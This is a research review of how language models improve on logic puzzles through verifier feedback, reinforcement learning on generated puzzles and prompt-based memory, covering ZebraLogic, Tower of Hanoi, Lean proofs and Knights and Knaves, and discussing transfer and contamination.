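When GPT-4o checked its own answers to ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles, the number it solved rose by 13 after the first check and fell by 9 after the second. A model that doesn't know whether its answer is right can turn a correct grid into a wrong one. Telling the model whether its answer is right removes that risk, but GPT-4o still fixed only about 31 of its 683 failures, and its score on the X-Large group stayed at 0.5%.

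The experiment has no control in which the model attempts each failed puzzle again from scratch, but the Best-of-N results allow a rough estimate of how much that would help. The share of puzzles that GPT-4o solved at least once rose from 31.7% with one attempt to 60.3% with 32, an average gain of nearly 6 points each time the number of attempts doubled. If the first doubling gave anything close to that, a fresh attempt would have helped GPT-4o more than the verdict did, which added 3.1 points.

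*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, 2024) had already reported a similar pattern with GPT-4 on an arithmetic game, graph colouring and planning problems. Performance collapsed when GPT-4 criticised its own answers and improved when a reliable external program checked them. Simply asking again after each failed check kept most of that improvement. A verifier can therefore help even if its messages contain almost no information, because it stops the process once an answer is right.

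### Correcting individual cells

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, gave models much more informative feedback on 573 of the larger ZebraLogic puzzles. After each answer, Z3 found the wrong cells, and the feedback corrected up to four of them, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The models got nine rounds of this, in one of three forms:

- **Multi-turn feedback** adds the corrections to the conversation, and the model writes a new answer with everything so far in view.
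- **Memory-based feedback** keeps only the latest answer and the three most recent sets of corrections.
- **In-place feedback** changes the model's own reasoning. An editor, GPT-5-mini, replaces Alice with Eric, deletes steps that relied on Alice being in house 1, and removes the final grid. The model then continues from the edited text.

All three models solved under 1% of the puzzles on their first try. The table shows the share they solved by the end.

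| Model | Multi-turn | Memory-based | In-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1% | 23.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 66.5% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 68.2% | 79.0% |

In-place feedback worked best for all three, and in the last round the models wrote less than half as much text with it as with multi-turn feedback. The editor made a fully appropriate change only 53.9% of the time, so a careful person might get better results. However, GPT-5-mini also decides which later steps to delete, so the models get some extra help from a stronger one.

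These gains can't come from extra attempts. The models ran at temperature zero, so retrying without feedback would have produced much the same answer. Even ten independent attempts, each with a 0.6% chance of success, would solve only about 6% of the puzzles.

But the scores are weak evidence of reasoning, because the feedback reveals the solution. Nine rounds of four corrections cover 36 cells, which is every cell of a 6×6 grid. A model could reach 100% by copying each correction and keeping it in later rounds.

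When Choi and colleagues withheld the correct values and told the model only that, for example, the name in house 1 wasn't Alice, almost all of the gain disappeared. The table shows the share of puzzles solved after five rounds.

| Model and method | With the correct value | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, multi-turn | 42.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, in-place | 58.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multi-turn | 35.6% | 1.7% |
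| Qwen2.5 7B, in-place | 67.2% | 4.9% |

Both versions allowed the same number of attempts and identified the same kind of error, so the correct values account for the difference. These small models could apply a correction but could rarely work one out, even when the feedback identified the wrong cell.

Choi and colleagues also tracked individual cells. With multi-turn feedback, the models kept over 90% of their correct cells from one round to the next. But in the later rounds they fixed fewer than one in ten of the wrong cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned, so they seldom used one correction to work out others. This was partly because the conversation was long. When the researchers cut it down to the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback, Gemma and Llama fixed more of these cells, although they also lost more correct ones.

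### Plain retries on a sliding-tile puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, included a plain retry as a control. They tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which the solver slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 board, one at a time, until the numbers are in order. Each model tried 50 puzzles with each of three prompts. One prompt gave only the rules, one added worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and one added examples of a systematic search.

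For each failed puzzle, the model got up to three more attempts under each of three conditions:

- **Repeat** presented the last legal position as a new puzzle and didn't mention the failure.
- **Specific** also explained what had gone wrong, such as which tile made an illegal move.
- **Suggestive** added the length of the shortest solution from that position.

In one example, the model's eighth move slid a tile that wasn't next to the empty space. The suggestive message named the tile, showed the board before that move and gave the length of the shortest solution, 12 moves. The model then solved the puzzle in 12 moves.

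GPT-5-Thinking with the search prompt had the best result, going from 15 of the 50 puzzles solved to 34 with suggestive feedback. The model also improved as feedback became more informative when it had only the rules, but more informative feedback made it do worse when it had the step-by-step examples.

The other models gained little from the content of the feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini each had a best score of 9 of 50 puzzles, which both reached with plain repeats. Gemini also reached it with suggestive feedback and the search prompt. Llama 3.1 8B solved none in any condition. With 50 puzzles, a difference of two or three between conditions could easily be due to chance.

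In the repeat condition, the verifier has already removed the illegal move and everything after it, and the model gets an accurate board, so it isn't quite starting fresh. The study therefore separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of trying again, but it doesn't separate the effect of trying again from that of saved progress. A second control that went back to the original board would have separated these two.

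Solving puzzles with saved progress also took a lot of time, tokens and moves. On the 34 puzzles it solved, GPT-5-Thinking used an average of 24 minutes, about 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, while the shortest solutions averaged 21 moves.

Schepanowski and Ling then tried feedback after every move. A program gave the model the current board, a list of all legal moves and its previous move, and the model picked one. None of the four models solved any puzzle within 50 moves. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time.

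A list of legal moves alone is weak help on this puzzle, because the solver has to look ahead to tell a good move from a bad one. The prompt also left out the earlier positions, so the model couldn't detect that it was about to repeat one. MAKER also had a model choose one move at a time to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, but its prompts included a strategy that made looking ahead unnecessary.

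### How a failed attempt can get in the way

The most thorough controls come from *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026), a study of formal mathematical proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step. Li and Li took problems that Qwen3.6-27B and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had failed and varied what the next prompt contained. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in four attempts.

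| What the prompt contained besides the problem | Qwen (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| The same, plus the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, plus the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, plus the failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
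| The same, plus the error message without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| The same, plus a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Each model did much worse when the prompt included its own failed proof. A failed proof of another theorem did little or no harm, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the drop. The models were copying, with Qwen reproducing its failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%, compared with 0.6% and 1.6% when the prompt showed a different proof.

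Qwen solved 45 problems with a bare instruction, 18 when the prompt included the failed proof, and 40 when the prompt included both the failed proof and the error message. The correct message worked better than one from another problem. Most of the gain came from problems where Qwen had used outdated Lean syntax, which the message flagged. A study that compared only the prompts with the failed proof would have concluded that feedback more than doubled Qwen's success, even though Qwen did no better with the error message than with the bare instruction.

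Li and Li also found no advantage for feedback in longer runs. With up to 64 attempts on 11 problems, Qwen solved 44.5% when it could see its earlier proofs and their errors and 62.8% when it started fresh each time. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few problems. DeepSeek-Prover solved 24.5% with feedback and 75.3% without it.

Similar copying occurs in games. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) gave eight small models positions in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, along with a record of an illegal move and the message that rejected it. On average, the record made the model about four times as likely to produce each token of the illegal move. Four models clearly showed this effect, and one showed the opposite. Telling the models not to repeat the move made no difference, but describing the failure without including the move removed most of the effect.

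For the Hanoi example, this suggests giving the model the position before move 4 and the reason for the failure, without quoting the illegal move. Gumaan's largest model has only 1.7 billion parameters, so stronger models may not need this precaution.

Retrying from the original prompt was the worst option in Gumaan's tests but did well in Li and Li's, probably because the two studies generated text differently. Gumaan's models always output the most likely token, so a model that had made an illegal move made it again when the prompt was unchanged. Li and Li sampled several different proofs, so a retry could turn out differently.

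### How people learn Tower of Hanoi from feedback

In *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023) tested whether feedback helped people learn as well as whether it helped them during the task. They recruited 100 people online who reported no experience with Tower of Hanoi and put them in five groups of 20. Each person tried ten 4-disk puzzles with one kind of feedback, then five 5-disk puzzles without any. The disks started on one peg, and people had to move them to a randomly chosen arrangement in at most 1.5 times the minimum number of moves.

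| Feedback during practice | 4-disk puzzles solved | 5-disk puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 28% |
| A rating after every move | 91.5% | 41% |
| A rating on request, for a small penalty | 62% | 35% |
| A halfway position to reach first | 52.5% | 22% |
| A halfway position and a rating after every move | 94% | 54% |

The rating was "good move +2" if the move brought the disks closer to the goal and "bad move −2" if it took them further away. Ratings made the practice puzzles much easier, which is unsurprising when there are at most three legal moves to choose from. The 5-disk results are better evidence of learning because those puzzles came without ratings.

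Everyone practised on ten puzzles, so the group without feedback is a control for practice alone. That group's scores didn't improve consistently over the ten puzzles. People who got ratings and halfway positions solved nearly twice as many 5-disk puzzles as the group without feedback (p = 0.0007). The gain from ratings alone is less certain (p = 0.039). Both tests appear to treat every puzzle as an independent result, although each person contributed five, so the p-values are probably too low.

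The halfway position had all the smaller disks on the spare peg, leaving the largest free to move. On its own, it didn't help, possibly because people were unsure which of two targets to aim for. People who could ask for ratings rarely asked, and they performed about as well in practice as those who got none.

The comparison with models holds only in part. The ratings resemble the suggestive hint in the sliding-tile study, since both depend on the length of the best remaining solution, but people got a new rating after every move. They could also see the disks, while a model that writes out a list of moves has to keep track of their positions.

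*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) is a closer match because its setup was roughly the one that people without ratings had. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time, and a program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each move.

The biggest difference is that people took what they had learned from the 4-disk puzzles into the 5-disk ones, whereas the models in the repair experiments got a separate conversation for each problem. The models' results can be compared with people's practice scores, but not with their 5-disk scores.

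## Can reinforcement learning on generated puzzles teach reasoning that transfers?

Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles makes a model much better at the puzzles it trains on, and usually at somewhat harder puzzles of the same kind. Its effect on other kinds of puzzle is smaller and harder to measure. In the two best-controlled comparisons, adding puzzles to a larger training programme raised scores in mathematics, science and code by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Some bigger gains on public mathematics tests may come from problems the models had already seen.

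Unlike feedback in a conversation, reinforcement learning changes the weights, so whatever the model learns from one puzzle is still there for the next.

### How GRPO turns scores into learning

When the scores come from a verifier, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One training step works like this:

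1. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same problem, for example ten.
2. The verifier scores each rollout.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores lie from the mean. This gives each rollout its advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

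In symbols, as in Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, the advantage of rollout i with score Rᵢ is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Suppose three of ten rollouts are correct and score 1, while the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.458. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout 0.7 / 0.458 = +1.53 and each wrong one −0.3 / 0.458 = −0.65. If only one rollout is correct, it gets +3 and the others get −0.33, so a success has a stronger effect when it is rare.

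GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a model writes 254 correct moves of the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi and then one wrong move, GRPO makes all 255 moves less likely. The probability of the correct moves recovers only because they also appear in successful rollouts, which is one reason GRPO needs so many samples. Nasvytis and colleagues note that GRPO can take hundreds of thousands of rollouts to make meaningful progress, and it did poorly when they tested it on a small number of problems.

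GRPO also limits how much one step can change the model. For each token, it divides the new probability by the old one and stops pushing when this ratio leaves a set range. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2 and a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 10%, GRPO stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 12%. The model then writes new rollouts with its updated weights.

The score also doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. This matters most for yes-or-no puzzles, where a model that guesses is right half the time. Sun and Meel trained models on such puzzles and let them use solvers like Z3. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing scores slightly worse on average than admitting ignorance. They added 1 if the formula the model passed to the solver was logically equivalent to the correct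 one.

### Groups that give no signal

If all ten rollouts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all ten succeed. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the probability of this for a group of N rollouts that each succeed with probability p:

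pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ.

For groups of ten, this gives:

| Chance of solving the puzzle | Groups that give no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model learns the most from puzzles it solves some of the time, and a generator with adjustable difficulty can supply them. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used other models to set the difficulty of 35 types of puzzle. They made the hardest instances just easy enough for DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini to solve at least once in ten attempts, and the easiest ones hard enough that ordinary chat models solved no more than half.

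These puzzles were still too hard for a model with 7 billion parameters, so Liu and colleagues made every type easier for it. On eight types, including Minesweeper, its accuracy stayed at zero throughout training, as the formula predicts for puzzles that a model never solves. Liu and colleagues dropped those types.

A curriculum raises the difficulty as the model improves. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and adding a letter whenever the model got more than 70% right over 20 training steps. It learned faster than the same model trained on all lengths at once, and ended up more accurate even on the longest words.

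Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, found less benefit from a curriculum. They trained a 7B model on logic puzzles about three to seven people, either adding one person at a time or mixing all sizes. The curriculum gave slightly higher scores midway through training, but they consider the difference too small to justify the added complexity. Before training, the model solved 40% of the three-person puzzles and 2% of the seven-person ones, so the mixture probably always contained some puzzles of a useful difficulty.

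The mix of difficulties can also affect what transfers. Using *Enigmata*, a collection of 36 types of puzzle, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) compared training on equal shares of easy, medium and hard puzzles with training on a mix that was 60% medium. Puzzle scores were similar, at 58.5% and 58.9%. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, scores were 56.6% with the equal mix and 48.0% with the medium-heavy one.

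### Learning from more than a score

Song and colleagues tried another way to learn from failures, adding a written critique to the score. Llama 3.1 8B attempted a puzzle, Qwen3-235B wrote a critique of the answer, and Llama tried again. The researchers used the critiques for self-distillation, which trains the model to produce the second attempt directly from the original problem, and for feedback modelling, which trains it to predict the critique. In the final test, the model had one attempt at each problem and no critique.

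| Share solved on the first attempt | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix | Shortest Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.8% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with one attempt | 37.3% | 12.5% | 38.5% |
| GRPO with a critique and a second attempt | 35.2% | 95.0% | 38.4% |
| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| Feedback modelling | 88.0% | 97.8% | 90.5% |

Ordinary GRPO with a second attempt didn't improve first attempts any further on two of the three puzzles. Its rewards can train a model to use a critique without improving the answers it gives before receiving one.

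Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the feedback mattered. But the model that wrote the critiques has about 30 times as many parameters as the model that learned from them, and some of the gain may come from the larger model's ability to solve the puzzles.

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on two grid games: FrozenLake, in which the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models didn't get the rules, and the only reward was 1 for finishing the game successfully. After a poor attempt, the model read the game's response, wrote its own critique and tried again. Training then taught it to repeat successful second attempts without the critique.

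Shi and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO ten attempts per problem and their reflection method five first attempts and five second attempts, to keep compute equal. On Sokoban, Qwen3 4B reached 87% with reflection and 6% with GRPO, while Olmo 3 7B reached 20% and 4%. The rules were hidden, so part of this gain may come from learning what the symbols mean and what each action does.

Both studies make training on a given puzzle more efficient. Their puzzle results don't show transfer, because the models were tested on new instances of the puzzles they trained on.

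### Three axes of generalisation

Transfer can mean solving harder instances of the same puzzle, solving other puzzles, or doing better in another subject such as mathematics. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, use 40 problem generators to separate three abilities:

- **Exploratory generalisation** applies a known method to harder instances, as in easy-to-hard generalisation.
- **Compositional generalisation** combines two methods that the model learned separately.
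- **Transformative generalisation** requires a new method because the familiar one fails or takes far too long.

The table lists the models and training data in the main studies. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

| Study | Models trained | Training problems | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Under 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles | 2 for a right answer and 1 for the format, with penalties for errors |
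| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B | Generated tasks, usually from one category | 1 for a right answer and 0.2 for the format |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | 16,000 easier or 33,000 harder puzzles | 1 only if both answer and format are right |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Equal amounts of puzzles and competition mathematics | Right or wrong |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 19,800 puzzles from Reasoning Gym | Right or wrong, with a written critique |
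| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, Olmo 3 7B | 10,000 FrozenLake and Sokoban problems | 1 for success, with the game's responses |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 problems per experiment | Right or wrong |

The studies also used different learning methods. Sun and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Stojanovski and colleagues all used GRPO, and Liu and colleagues used a variant of it. Chen and colleagues used a version of PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. Xie and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++. They found PPO the most accurate and GRPO the weakest, but chose REINFORCE++ because PPO was much slower.

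### Harder instances of the same puzzle

The evidence for transfer is strongest for Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. In an example from Xie and colleagues, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver were a knave, his statement would be false, which would make Zoey a knave too. But then Zoey's claim that Oliver isn't a knight would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Oliver is a knight, and Zoey is a knave because her claim about him is false.

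| People in the puzzle | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% |
| 6 | 6% | 91% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% |
| 8 | 1% | 67% |

The training puzzles had three to seven people, so the eight-person result tests easy-to-hard generalisation. A random guess would be right one time in 256, so the model clearly learned something that carries over. But eight people is only one more than the largest training size, and accuracy had already started to fall at seven. Testing on larger puzzles would show how far the ability extends.

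Sun and colleagues also found strong transfer on logic-grid puzzles like those in ZebraLogic. After they trained Qwen2.5 7B on the two easiest levels, its accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on new puzzles at those levels and reached 83% on harder ones.

Other subjects transferred less well. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points on the trained levels and 8 points on harder ones. In greatest common factor problems, difficulty increases with the size of the answer. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% whether training covered levels 1 and 2 or levels 1 to 4. One possible reason is that a model can learn the method from small numbers but still make too many arithmetic errors on large ones, as with the long move lists in Tower of Hanoi.

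### Other puzzles

To test transfer between puzzles, Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 2.0 in cognition and 3.3 in games. With three runs on 50 test problems each, the gain in games is about five more correct answers out of 150.

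They then trained models on one category and tested them on others:

| Tested on | Before training | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | 52.9% | – | 45.6% |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% | – | 16.4% | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | 23.2% | – | 6.8% |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | 24.9% | 24.7% |
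| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | 28.9% | 22.5% |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% | – | 7.6% | – |
| ARC (visual patterns as text) | 6.5% | 4.2% | – | – | 4.3% |

Surprisingly, several of these gains are larger than the gains within a category. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points, although the model did poorly on the games themselves. Stojanovski and colleagues see this as evidence of reasoning skills that apply across domains.

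Part of the gain could come from the answer format. Training on any category teaches a model where to put its answer, and an answer that the verifier can't find counts as wrong. Stojanovski and colleagues leave the format bonus out of these scores, but this doesn't rule out the effect. A control model trained only on the format bonus would help separate this effect from gains in reasoning.

Scores on established logic tests also rise, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 base models, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. On KOR-Bench, a test of unfamiliar rules and puzzles, their 7B model went from 11.6% to 48.1%. The standard instruction-following version of the same model, a more relevant baseline, scores 38.6%, which puts the gain at 9.5 points. Their 32B model scored 62.2%, compared with 54.7% for the standard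 version.

On BBEH, a harder logic test, the 32B model scored 25.5%, compared with 17.5% for the standard version, but the 7B model scored 8.0%, compared with 12.4% for its standard version. The training data also shares puzzle types with these tests, because Liu and colleagues took many of their types from KOR-Bench, BBEH and a related test. They found no identical problems in the two sets, but the models did practise some of the same kinds of puzzle.

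More variety in the training puzzles also seems to help. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* used AI agents to expand 400 puzzle families into 953. Other agents wrote code to solve each puzzle and filter out faulty ones. The paper reports that, controlling for the amount of data, training on the evolved puzzles improved results by 5.2 points on SynLogic's puzzles and 5.5 points on BBH, an easier relative of BBEH.

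### Mathematics, science and code

Xie and colleagues report that training on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles improved a model's results by 125% on AIME problems and by 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. These are relative increases, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%.

The models that Liu and colleagues trained on puzzles alone, without any mathematics problems, did about as well as the standard versions on two mathematics tests and better on a third:

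| Test | 7B standard | 7B trained on puzzles | 32B standard | 32B trained on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| MATH 500 | 76.4% | 71.8% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

An AIME year has only 30 problems, so the 7B model's gain is about one problem and the 32B model's is about three. Both trained models beat their base versions by 7 to 25 points on MATH 500 and AMC 2023. That is a real gain from puzzles alone, but much of it may come from learning to answer questions step by step, which the standard versions had already learned in other ways.

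When a training programme combines imitation with reinforcement learning, gains from imitation can be wrongly credited to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' 32B model scored 16.6% on AIME 2024 before this training. Learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to puzzles and mathematics problems raised its score to 62.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised its puzzle score from 46.6% to 62.6%, but its AIME score ended at 60.6%.

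The clearest evidence comes from pairs of models that started from the same point and trained for about the same number of steps, but only one model in each pair trained on puzzles. Liu and colleagues compared two 32B models, and Chen and colleagues compared two versions of ByteDance's 200B Seed1.5-Thinking.

| Model | Test | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | 34.5% | 35.8% |
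| Qwen2.5 32B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 74.0% | 75.9% |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.3% | 78.1% |

All seven differences are positive, which would be unlikely if puzzles had no effect and the tests were independent. But each difference is small, neither study gives a margin of error for it, and repeating the same training run could easily change the score by as much. The Qwen result is better than it looks, because the model did slightly better in mathematics and programming after less practice in them. The number of training steps was fixed, so each puzzle replaced a problem from one of those subjects.

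One reason to expect some transfer is that puzzles exercise general habits. Zeng and colleagues argue that even working through a simple recursive function by hand can involve breaking up a problem, checking the work and going back after a mistake. Training does make these habits more common in models' writing. Answers from Xie and colleagues' model grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 and contained more words such as "verify". But in another of their runs, answers kept growing while accuracy didn't improve, so longer answers alone aren't enough.

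### Combining skills and finding new methods

The other two axes in *OMEGA* test whether a model can do more than repeat a method on larger problems, and the results are much weaker. To test compositional generalisation, Sun and colleagues trained a model on two skills separately, then gave it problems that need both. For example, they trained it to find the greatest common factor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, then asked it for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

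The model improved on many of the separate skills. For example, its accuracy on a task about rotating polygons rose from 13% to 69%. On problems that combined skills, it typically gained less than 6 points. In follow-up tests, it gained 7.5 to 15 points on some pairs of skills, but the gain shrank or disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced one or both skills.

For transformative generalisation, one training problem asks how many different five-letter words can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. The familiar method is to count the cases separately, which gives 30 words with one C, 60 with two and 40 with three, or 130 in total. The test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of A, B and C. Counting cases for every n would be impractical, but the excluded words are easy to count. With no limit on the letters there are 3ⁿ words, and only the three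 that repeat one letter throughout need too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on problems that the familiar method can solve, by 56 points for matrix rank. On problems that need a new method, accuracy often stayed at 0%. The only notable gain was 10 points in one setting, and it came from simpler variants that the model solved with the familiar method. On matrix rank problems that need a new method, accuracy was 70% before training and fell by 30 points, apparently because training strengthened the model's preference for the familiar method.

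GRPO can only reinforce rollouts that the model produces, so a model that never tries the shortcut gets no reward for it. This limit applies to the 7B model in the study, but a stronger model that sometimes finds the shortcut by itself could learn to use it more often.

### Learning or recall?

Xie and colleagues tested whether their model had memorised its training puzzles by making small changes to them, such as replacing one person's statement or reordering the statements. They calculated a memorisation score by multiplying the model's accuracy on the original puzzles by the share of solved puzzles it got wrong after the change. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles and fails a fifth of those after the change would score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With reinforcement learning, test accuracy rose while the memorisation score barely changed or fell. When they instead trained the model to imitate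 its own correct answers, the memorisation score rose quickly and test accuracy improved only slightly.

Newly generated puzzles can still repeat material from the training set. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on Enigmata puzzles, including crosswords that a program assembled from a pool of clues. In the test crosswords, 84.8% of the clue-answer pairs also appeared word for word in the training set. A model could do well by remembering them, so the researchers removed the crosswords.

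A larger problem with public mathematics tests is that scores can rise even when the training rewards carry no information about which answers are right. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers also raised accuracy. These rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama. Since random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, the gain had to come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues traced part of it to GRPO's limit on step size, which tends to favour habits the model already has, such as writing its reasoning as computer code.

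Mingqi Wu and colleagues then argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that contamination explained much of the result. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It never did so on a set of newer problems. They also randomly generated long arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, while random and wrong rewards didn't help.

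This matters for the puzzle studies because most of them tested Qwen2.5 models on public mathematics problems. All the AIME and AMC problems that Xie and colleagues used were public before Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, Qwen2.5 3B gained 9.7 points on MATH and Llama 3.2 3B gained 1.1. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, which is less than the margin of error. Contamination could explain why Qwen gained so much more on MATH, but so could other differences between the models.

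Memorization is a less likely explanation for the gains on the puzzles themselves. A model that solved 1% of eight-person Knights and Knaves puzzles before training and 67% afterwards can't have been recalling the answers to freshly generated ones. Memorization is also less likely to explain the differences between models trained with and without puzzle data, because both models in each pair started from the same weights and could recall the same problems.

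## How can a model learn from puzzles without changing its weights?

A frozen model can still learn if a program records the model's past attempts and adds part of that record to each new prompt. Researchers have tried five such methods on Tower of Hanoi, ZebraLogic, MathGAP and matchstick arithmetic. The last column of the table gives the average length of the text that each method adds to a prompt, as Nasvytis and colleagues measured it.

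| Method | What it stores | How it chooses what the model sees | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic retrieval | Whole past attempts | Similarity to the new puzzle | 33,600 |
| MemRL | Summaries of past attempts, each with a value score | Similarity and value | 32,700 |
| GEPA | One prompt for the whole task | The same prompt for every puzzle | 1,290 |
| CORE | Short written insights | Measured usefulness on similar puzzles | 920 |
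| HExA | A bank of skills and mistakes | The highest-scoring entries for the task | not measured |

### Storing whole attempts

Episodic retrieval is the simplest method. In the version Nasvytis and colleagues tested, each learning step is one attempt at a training puzzle. The program saves the full attempt with the verifier's verdict and computes an embedding of the puzzle, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. For each new puzzle, the program finds the most similar puzzle the model solved and the most similar one it failed, and puts both attempts in the prompt.

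Putting past attempts in the prompt keeps all the evidence, but puzzles that look similar can need different solutions. In matchstick arithmetic, VI = VII + I and III = III + III look alike, but the first needs a stick moved between numerals and the second needs the plus sign changed. The attempts are also long, and the model has to work out which part of them matters.

The copying of failed attempts that Li and Li observed is less of a risk here, because the memory contains no earlier attempts at a held-out puzzle.

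### MemRL: summaries with a value score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, add a score for how well things went when a memory was in the prompt. Each memory holds the task, the experience and a number Q, which starts at 0. One learning step works like this:

1. The program finds the 5 or 10 stored tasks most similar to the new one, ignoring any below a similarity threshold.
2. It puts similarity and Q on the same scale, averages them, and adds the 3 or 5 memories with the highest average to the prompt.
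3. The model attempts the task, and the verifier returns a reward r.
4. The program updates every memory it used with Q ← Q + 0.3 × (r − Q).
5. A language model summarises the attempt, and the program stores the summary as a new memory.

The summary of a successful attempt is a script of three to five steps, while that of a failed attempt is a short reflection on what went wrong. Most of the published templates store the full attempt next to the summary, which probably explains why MemRL adds almost as much text as episodic retrieval.

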